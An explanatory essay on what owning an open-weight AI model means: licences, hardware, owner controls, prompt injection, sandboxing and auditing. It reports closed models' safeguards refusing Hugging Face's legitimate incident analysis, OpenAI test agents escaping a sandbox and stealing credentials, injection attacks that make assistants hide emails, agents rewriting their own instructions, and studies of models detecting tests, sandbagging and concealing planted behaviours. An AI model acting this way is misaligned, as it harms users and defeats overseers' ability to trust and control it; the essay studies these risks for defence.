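# Owning an AI model: whether open weights and personal fine-tuning make its behaviour verifiable or accountable

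## What does a person own when they own a model?

In the everyday sense, owning an AI model means having a copy of it and deciding how that copy runs and what happens to it. Anyone with a suitable computer can now download a capable language model (a program that answers requests by predicting text), train it further on their own documents and run it without its developer knowing. Companies sell this as an alternative to renting, but they also use the word "own" for arrangements that give the customer much less.

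A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a request into a reply. To set them, the developer, meaning whoever trains and releases the original model, runs an automatic procedure over enormous quantities of text. The procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and no person picks the value of any single weight. Anyone who has the file of weights and ordinary software to run it has the model.

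With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps that file. Users send requests to the developer's computers and receive replies. The developer can monitor this traffic, refuse some requests, and replace or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually from a site such as Hugging Face. The developer cannot recall those copies. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, while others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

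"Fully open-source" is a stronger description, and people often apply it to models that don't meet it. Open-source software comes with its source code, the form a programmer would choose for making changes. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that the nearest equivalent for a model is the training data together with the code and settings of the training run. Most well-known open-weight models come without these. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Inkling* that the training-data documentation for Inkling, an open-weight model from July 2026, has "almost nothing of interest in it".

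Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights or adds a few new ones. Nobel and colleagues give the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Individuals can do this because fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than the original training.

### Four arrangements with one name

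In the simplest sense, a person's "own model" is one they have downloaded and run at home. Nobody else sees their requests, and the model stays the same until they change it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this stability as an advantage, alongside privacy and freedom from outside suppliers.

Someone who fine-tunes that model at home goes a step further, because the resulting version exists nowhere else. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what it takes to load the model at its original precision. Methods that train only a small number of added weights need less memory but lose some performance.

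In a third arrangement, the customer trains a model on a rented service and can take the result away. One such service is Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by Mira Murati, made generally available in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the customer writes a short script and supplies the data, and the service spreads the work over many graphics processors. Thinking Machines released its model Inkling on 15 July 2026 as a base for this kind of customisation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* presented the release as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can make their own.

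Thinking Machines Lab also has reasons other than price. Its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that useful knowledge is local and mostly unwritten, and that one model trained in one place cannot absorb it. It makes the same argument about values. It claims that prompting changes a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits, so people who want a model with their own values have to train the weights. The essay offers no experiments on whether training the weights gives that much control.

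A Tinker customer downloads only an adapter, a small set of added weights that does nothing without the base model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights*. The lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes how to run the adapter alongside the base model or merge the two into one standalone model. Either way, somebody has to supply the base model and a machine big enough to run it.

Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company keeps ownership of its base models and claims none in the changes a customer makes to them. It promises not to train on customers' data, but it may monitor what they do and may end the agreement at any time by written notice. Customers then have 30 days to export their weights, unless the company ended the agreement because they broke its rules, in which case it promises no such period. A customer who has not yet downloaded their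 weights therefore depends on the company about as much as any user of a closed model does. The terms date from January 2026, before Inkling's release, and they exclude the company's own models from the list of downloadable weights unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The public release of Inkling probably amounts to that agreement, but a careful customer might check with the company.

Finally, some personalised models never leave their host. When Nobel and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI let customers fine-tune the models behind ChatGPT, but only through its own interface, with the customer's data on OpenAI's servers and no access to the weights. Marketing for hosted assistants can still promise ownership. Personal AI's *Yor Data, Your AI* tells customers "You own it entirely" and goes on to promise privacy and control over data. Those may be worth having, but a customer could have all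 of them without possessing the model's weights. Thinking Machines runs both kinds of business, and its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* cover proprietary models that users may not download or fine-tune.

### Possession, permission, alteration, exclusion

Someone who owns a bicycle ordinarily has it, may lawfully ride it, can repaint it, and can stop other people from taking it. With a model, a person can have some of these without the others. The four arrangements compare as follows.

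| Arrangement | Possession of the weights | Permission to use them | Power to alter them | Power to exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded, run at home | Yes | From the developer's licence | Yes, so far unused | From this copy only; anyone can download another |
| Fine-tuned at home | Yes | From the developer's licence, which may cover altered versions | Yes | From the altered version, while it stays private |
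| Trained on a rented service, then exported | Only after download | From the licence and the service's terms | Through the service, then freely | From the customer's changes, once they have left the service |
| Personalised but not exportable | No | From the service's terms, while they last | Only in the ways the host offers | Other customers perhaps, the host never |

Anyone who can store the file of an open-weights model can possess it outright. They have almost no power to exclude others, since anyone else can download the same model. They can keep private only their own copy, their conversations with it and any changes they make to it. Many buyers care most about excluding the developer, who can no longer watch the model being used or switch it off.

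An owner has a lot of power to alter a model, but that power is limited. Nobel and colleagues point out that an owner without the training data can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it, and can only guess at the source of a flaw. Their further claim that nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build the next best thing now looks too strong. Axios reported that Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but, in the final phase, used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. So an open model's outputs can help a competitor build a successor, even if its weights do not. But the narrower point still holds, because someone who owns a copy of Inkling cannot rerun the training that produced it.

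People use the word "owner" in different ways. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the "model owner" is usually the organisation that trained the model, though the term also covers some cases of fine-tuning on proprietary data. For checking a model's behaviour and assigning blame for it, a more useful definition is whoever holds a copy of the weights and decides how it runs. That person may have legal title only to the computer.

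### What a licence permits

Licences for open-weight models vary widely in what they permit. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, is at the permissive end. It lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence and mark the files they changed. Its copyright permission is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to the terms.

By contrast, Nobel and colleagues found that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 fails the Open Source Definition, the software industry's usual test, on several counts. It excludes companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, unless Meta grants them a licence, and it lists purposes for which nobody may use the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, quoted in Willison (2025), is less restrictive. It requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars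 in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Thresholds this high don't affect a person with a model at home, but a list of forbidden purposes does.

Inkling comes with both kinds of document. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 label, but under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), anyone who downloads them also agrees to a long list of restrictions, which covers modified versions. The list includes weapons and fraud, as one would expect, but also things an ordinary owner might do, such as providing unlicensed medical, legal or financial advice, or automating decisions that affect someone's housing or employment. The company may revise the list at any time, and continued use counts as acceptance.

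A user on Hugging Face objected that the policy would have to accompany every fine-tuned version, and that the release should either state this in a notice file or drop the Apache label. The objection seems right, because irrevocable permission to use the model for any purpose conflicts with a list of forbidden purposes that can grow later. Someone who reads only the label will be mistaken about what they agreed to. For NVIDIA's hosted trial, NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* places use of the model under NVIDIA's own agreement and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information.

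It is unsettled whether anyone has a property right in a model's weights. Copyright protects what a person authors, but an automatic procedure sets the weights, and it is unclear how far choosing the data and method makes the developer the author of the weights. Trade secrecy ends when the developer publishes them. If neither protection applies, a licence is only a contract, which would bind the person who accepted it but perhaps not someone they gave a copy to. Someone who fine-tunes their own copy may likewise have no right to stop others from copying that version if it leaks.

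Rights in the training material are a separate worry, because a developer cannot give the model's owner permissions that it never had. Thinking Machines acknowledges, in a passage that Willison quotes, that its datasets include content that "may be subject to intellectual property protection".

### What fits on a machine at home

For the largest models the obstacle to ownership is memory more than law. To run a model at a usable speed, a computer normally has to hold all of its weights in fast memory. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a step known as quantisation, cuts the file to about a quarter, at some cost in accuracy. A byte has 8 bits, so a model with 35 billion parameters (for this purpose, another word for weights) needs

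35 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 17.5 billion bytes, or 17.5 GB.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The same sum gives

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB,

which is eighty times as much.

These figures are minimums. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes around 20% more memory than the weights alone, and published requirements roughly match that. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so its weights take up 488 GB at 4 bits, while Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists a requirement of 600 GB. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because all of them have to be loaded.

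With 20% added, the 35-billion-parameter model needs 21 GB and fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. Kimi K3 needs nearly 1.7 TB, or twelve of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre processors at 141 GB each. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $32,000 per processor, so the processors alone would cost about $384,000.

Enthusiasts with money can run some very large models on desktop computers. Willison (2025) reported that in November 2025 a developer ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studios with 512 GB each. Heavier compression also reduces the hardware needed. Hugging Face describes a version of Inkling, compressed towards 1 bit per weight, that is 86% smaller and keeps about 74% of the original's accuracy on one measure. An owner who runs a version compressed that heavily may no longer be running the model that its developer tested.

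People can own small models outright, but most will run the largest ones on other people's machines. They can rent a bare computer and load the weights themselves, or use managed hosting, where another company looks after everything. Hugging Face offers Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter sibling of Inkling, on rented hardware for $22 an hour. Either way, users keep the legal freedom to move the model elsewhere, which has some value, but they give up the physical possession that would keep outsiders away from it.

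### How far open models trail closed ones

*Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that more organisations are now training and releasing strong models, although many observers expected rising training costs to leave only a few companies in the field. This supply depends on developers' goodwill, however, and some now withhold their weights.

In July 2026 the best open models were still behind the best closed ones, by margins that depended heavily on the task. In a comparison that Thinking Machines published on Inkling's Hugging Face model card, GLM 5.2 was the best open model in competition mathematics, with 99.2% against 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on repairing real software, GLM 5.2 scored 62.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. On short factual questions, the best open score was 57.0% and the best closed score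 was 77.3%. Inkling was behind GLM 5.2 on most of the tests both models took, and Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not the strongest model available.

Kimi K3 was released too late for that comparison. Benchmarks from its developer, Moonshot, as summarised by Willison, put it mostly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If those results hold up, the leading open model was about one release behind the best closed models. This gap is hard to express in months, because the lag would be near zero in mathematics and much longer in factual recall. The gap is larger for people running models at home, because the open models closest to the frontier need hundreds of gigabytes or more.

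### Three claims about ownership

People who recommend owning a model usually expect more from it than a file and permission to use it. One claim is that the owner can check the model by examining and testing its weights. Another is that outsiders, such as customers, auditors and regulators, can check which model is running and how it behaves without taking the owner's word for it. A claim about a model is verifiable, in this sense, when someone can check it without trusting whoever makes it. A third claim is that when the model does harm, others can identify someone responsible, call on them to explain, and make them bear the consequences. Having the weights clearly matters for the owner's own checks. It is much less clear what it does for an outsider who cannot see the machine, or for a person harmed by a model that one company trained, a stranger fine-tuned and a third party hosted.

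## How far does an owner control what the model does?

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can control it in seven main ways. They can keep a fixed version, write its standing instructions, fine-tune it, limit what it can reach, require a person's approval before it acts, log its activity and switch it off. The first three influence what the model writes. The other four limit the effects of what it writes, and matter most for agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account.

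### Keeping a fixed version

No provider can change a downloaded model or shut it down, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as a benefit of open weights, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Customers of a closed model have no such assurance, and a government can also cut off their access. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving reports of a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks. Someone who already has a model's weights can keep running it through an interruption like that.

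A model's behaviour can change even if its file doesn't, because replies also depend on the instructions, the software that runs the model and the material it reads. An unchanged file also keeps any faults. When researchers find a flaw in a closed model, the provider can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't update or recall the copies people have already downloaded. Each owner has to hear about the new version, download it, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. Some owners will prefer the old version because of the flaw. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

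The security of the software around a model also depends on its owner. F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* reports a 293-day scan that found 175,000 machines exposing Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, to the internet. Nearly half advertised that the model could use tools. F5 sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but each owner still has to install any safer settings that Ollama's makers publish.

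### Standing instructions and fine-tuning

Standing instructions (the system prompt) are text that the software places before every conversation. The owner can word them however they like, but the model may not comply. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which instructions conflicted. In some, the user asked for something that the standing instructions ruled out. The user might, for instance, ask for "a couple of examples" when the instructions banned the word "example". The models followed the standing instructions in these scenarios 84.6% of the time on average. In other scenarios, the conflicting instruction came from text that a tool had returned, and the models did what the user wanted only 69.6% of the time.

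Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so an owner's choice of model may matter more than how they word their instructions. McCauley and his co-authors work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, but other research supports a similar conclusion. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reviews studies in which instructions became less effective over a long conversation, or less reliable when there were more of them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites tests in which compliance fell as the text grew longer and the instructions more complex. An owner who adds a rule after every failure may therefore make the model less likely to follow the existing rules.

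Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so an owner can use it to alter the model's tone, its knowledge of a specialist field or its readiness to refuse without repeating instructions in every conversation. But fine-tuning works through examples, and an owner can't be sure how the model will respond to a request unlike any of them. Fine-tuning can also weaken safe behaviour that the owner meant to keep.

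### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into its systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. To work out what the agent had done, Hugging Face wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent none of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI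 gives us 7 bullets*, later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The case shows that ownership can free a user from a provider's refusals when those refusals do harm. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The case is weaker evidence that owners can shape a model's behaviour, because Hugging Face describes running GLM 5.2, not retraining it. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM 5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software attacks. So Hugging Face probably avoided refusals because Z.ai had made the model more permissive. With a stricter open-weight model, Hugging Face might have met the same refusals and had to remove them first. CAISI says users can do this with any model they host themselves.

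The case also doesn't show that GLM 5.2 is safe, or that safeguards do more harm than good. A model that will examine attack code for a defender may also help an attacker, and we can't learn from one incident how many attacks the same safeguards prevented. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". At the time, it did not know who was behind the break-in, and suggested that the attacker might be using either an unrestricted open-weight model or a closed one with its safeguards defeated. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own, running in an internal test, so the attack gives little evidence of what criminals do with open weights.

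Reading the log also put GLM 5.2 at risk of manipulation, because the attacking agents had written much of it. Test results differ on how well the model resists manipulation. CAISI found it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. F5 Labs' *Chinese open-weight AI models* gives it 46.58 on an index of resistance to common attacks, well below the 81.13 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

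### Why strangers' text can steer a model

A model that reads emails, web pages or logs may obey instructions contained in them, a problem known as prompt injection. The software joins the owner's instructions, the request and the outside document into a single run of text, and the model predicts what should come next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that nothing in this process separates instructions from material to read. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

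Databases had a similar weakness in the 1990s, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database carried them out. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. David C thinks nobody may ever manage this separation for language models. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed.

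Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured those odds in a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, some open-weight. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To win, participants usually had to cause the harm and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

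Every model failed at least once. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably do worse on a single try. A real attacker can also try again. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39,

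or 39%. Newer models haven't removed the problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of August 2026, text planted in outside material succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. Direct attacks by a user succeeded in about 0.05%.

Ownership doesn't help here, because the model processes the same run of text on a laptop as in a data centre. It may make things slightly worse, since an attacker can download the same weights and practise in private until an attack works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common.

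### Buterin's laptop

An owner can assume that the model will sometimes follow text it should ignore, and limit the damage this can do. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes a personal system that works this way. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a network for digital money and contracts, wanted to keep his private life off companies' servers and protect himself from his own agent.

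He mostly uses Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on a laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 graphics processor that has 24 GB of memory. It produces about 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and he finds anything under 50 too annoying to use. A larger version with 122 billion parameters didn't fit on that laptop, and ran at about 20 tokens a second on two machines with 128 GB.

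Most of this work happens inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. A program started there can access one folder and any other files Buterin has listed, and he decides which network connections it may use. If text on a web page leads the model to look for his tax return, the model can't open it unless it is in the folder or on the list. The sandbox doesn't protect the files inside the folder, which the model may need for its work and can still damage.

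A separate program controls access to Buterin's email and to Signal, a messaging service. Through it, the model can read messages and send messages to Buterin. If the model drafts a message to anyone else, a window opens and Buterin has to confirm it. The program requires only his approval, but for risky actions in general he recommends that both the person and the model agree, in the hope that they make different mistakes. When he tested the system with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time and warned him against it the second, but he doesn't count on that happening with a cleverer scam. For an agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, he would allow spending of up to $100 a day without confirmation.

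Human approval works well for a single email, because the person sees everything they are approving, but less well for a task with hundreds of steps. Buterin admits that people get absent-minded and fall for tricks, and Dziemian and colleagues say that agents' records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Someone who approves a summary instead is trusting the model to describe its own actions, and a hijacked model may describe them falsely.

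Buterin warns readers not to copy his setup and assume that it is secure. The threats he worries about include backdoors, hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. He also suggests that, in future, only models without internet access should see private messages. For now, an agent that has read his mail could leak a detail through a web search, which needs no confirmation. He also still used a closed model, because his local one isn't always good enough. When it failed at a difficult piece of cryptography, he sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at the first attempt.

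### Logs and the off switch

Logs help an owner find out what went wrong but don't prevent it. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, partly because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts leave traces. An attacker who has practised on an identical copy of the model will leave fewer traces. The owner also has to keep the log and the other controls where the agent can't change them. Security researchers quoted by Buterin found that OpenClaw, a popular agent program, could rewrite its own standing instructions without human approval.

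An owner can switch off their own copy of a model at any time, and so can a business that offers a chatbot. *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) quotes an account of how the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. But switching off a model doesn't recall emails it has already sent or affect anyone else's copy, and somebody has to notice the problem first. The agents' attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, according to Forlini, and OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, which it could do because it had never released the weights.

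### When an agent needs broad access

Permissions give an owner firmer control than training does. Training makes bad behaviour less likely, whereas a permission holds whatever the model writes, as long as the software that enforces it works. OpenAI, for example, had kept the agents that attacked Hugging Face in a sandbox without open internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. One lesson OpenAI drew is that security controls must be independent, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. Artifactory's maker has fixed that flaw, but nobody has a comparable fix for prompt injection.

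An assistant that runs someone's whole inbox and pays their bills is a harder case. It sees private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is handling text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The rule would prevent a stranger's email from making the assistant pay anyone. But it would also prevent the assistant from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email, and The Record reports an admission that the approach would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

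Narrower permissions recover some of this usefulness. An owner might let the assistant pay only companies on a list, and only up to a monthly limit. Other actions are harder to restrict. In the competition's fake marketing email, the harmful step was marking a message as read, which any email assistant needs to be able to do. A permission to do this covers harmful uses as well as good ones, and an owner who has to approve every use gains little over reading the email themselves. *IronCurtain*, Provos's description of a personal agent with a sandbox, separate credentials and an audit log, adds that agents can drift from what their user intended even without an attacker.

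The claim holds for an agent with broad access, but it gives less assurance. Permissions still limit the damage, but the more the agent can do, the higher that limit has to be. The model's training and some luck determine what happens within it. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

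## What can an owner check with the weights in hand?

An owner can easily check whether the file on their disk is the one the developer published. It is much harder to check how the model will behave, and having the weights helps less than one might expect.

### Checking the file

An owner can check that they have the developer's file by computing its cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program derives from the file's contents, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash. If the two hashes match, the owner has the developer's file, even if it came from a site they don't trust, as long as an attacker couldn't also have replaced the published hash.

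A matching hash is no evidence that the model is good, since a developer can publish a correct hash for a badly behaved model. The hash also doesn't cover the software that runs the model, and it stops matching once anyone fine-tunes or compresses the weights. Someone who downloads a compressed copy of Inkling can compare it only with a hash from whoever compressed it, and has to trust that person's work. Owners can still record the hash of their own finished version to check later whether the file has changed.

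### Testing by sample

The obvious way to learn how a model behaves is to try it. Suppose an owner gives a model n independent test tasks and it fails none of them. If it really fails a fraction p of the time, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one that solves

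(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that still allows about one failure a day. An owner might accept this if each failure is a misfiled invoice, but probably not if it is a confidential email sent to the wrong client. The true rate may be far below 0.1%, but these tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a year at the same workload would take about 1.1 million clean tests (3 × 365,000), and someone would have to check the model's answer in each one.

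This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will meet. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without some further assumption. The assumption of random sampling often fails. A model that passed 3,000 tests on English invoices may do badly on Portuguese ones when the owner takes on customers in Brazil. The bound is even less useful against an attacker, who searches for the rare request that works instead of picking requests at random.

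### When a model can recognise a test

The sampling assumption also fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They showed each model 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each record was. A model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the four open models among them scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

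These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted. They did not measure whether models that notice a test act on noticing it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using open-weight models small enough for many owners to run. Of 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters, 24 beat chance at recognising tests. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Much of this success seems to have come from recognising the format. On prompts where benchmark style no longer indicated a testing purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

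They also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. With no introduction, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, they complied 13.2% of the time, so telling a model that it is being tested can make it look safer than it is. But compliance was even lower, at 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real, so the models don't seem to be behaving better just because they are being assessed. Perhaps they become more cautious at any hint that something is at stake. Either way, owners should word their tests carefully, because describing a request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

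Unlike the people who write public benchmarks, owners can save requests from their own daily work and use them as tests, which keeps the format realistic and makes the sample more representative. These tests don't cover dangerous situations that have never come up in that work, which are often the ones an owner most wants to test.

### What access to the weights adds

Apart from the hash, every check so far also works on a closed model. Casper and colleagues argue that query-only ("black-box") access is not enough for a serious audit. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The results therefore depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself isn't reliable either,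 because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

Someone with the weights can also record all of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a request. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't seem to pander. Access to the activations lets the auditor test whether a classifier can tell from them if the user said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model has nothing to base that kind of pandering on.

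That would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations in which the model behaved politely. It wouldn't be proof, because the information could be present but undetected. Finding the information wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model may register something without using it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models it studied distinguish tests from real use in their activations, but this doesn't show how much their behaviour depends on that distinction. An owner can investigate further by changing those activations while the model runs. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which weakening or strengthening the signal for "this is a test" changed how safely a model behaved.

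*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on any model, whatever its design, and the results are examples of what the system actually does. Activations have to be interpreted, and the interpretation may be wrong. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have internal access as well as queries. They differ on how much the extra access is worth, which depends on how good the interpretation tools are.

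### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with an earlier version is one of the more promising uses of its weights. An owner who has fine-tuned a model, or downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned version, can usually get the original too and look for what changed.

The simplest method uses only the models' replies, not their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) sends both models the same 1,000 requests from real conversations, has another language model describe how each pair of replies differs, and groups the differences that recur. This is competitive with a more elaborate method, but it can find only differences that show up in the replies to those requests, so it could easily miss a change that appears on one rare topic.

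Comparing a model's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning can reveal a change without a request that triggers it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the two versions' activations often differ on the first few words of random text in a way that reflects the fine-tuning. Adding an exaggerated form of this difference to the model's activations can make it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that each version gives to every possible next word, and reports finding hidden objectives in harder cases where an earlier comparison method had failed.

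These methods may work better in experiments than in practice, because experimenters usually fine-tune a model on one narrow subject, which leaves a concentrated trace. Comparing the developer's original model with the fine-tuned version also can't reveal faults in the original that fine-tuning left unchanged.

### Searching for behaviour that someone has planted

The best evidence on how well these tools work comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a concealed behaviour and another group, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In an early game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training, trained it further to conceal this objective, and gave the model to four teams. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

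The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners later set a harder problem, in which auditors could also fail by flagging harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two had learned to hide some of their ability in tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, meant to confuse the auditors. After spending 160 person-hours questioning the models and reading their activations, the auditors identified one of the two models that were hiding ability, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

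The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This raised their score to two out of five, still slightly worse than guessing at random. However, training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to make the models that were hiding ability perform at full strength. This didn't identify them reliably, because harmless models sometimes improved too. An owner who wants to know the worst a model could do may not need to know whether it was hiding ability. They can train it on examples of the task, see how well it then performs, and plan for that. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance might be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms for its own reasons, rather than because someone trained it to.

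Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

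The tools that read or altered activations added little. They raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest kind of model, and lowered it slightly on the models with the strongest training against confession. The best tool had another language model write many opening fragments of text, which the target continued outside the usual conversation format. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

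A similar tool had the target model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped the auditor find this. But when the model wrote the user's message, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor worked out the behaviour from that clue.

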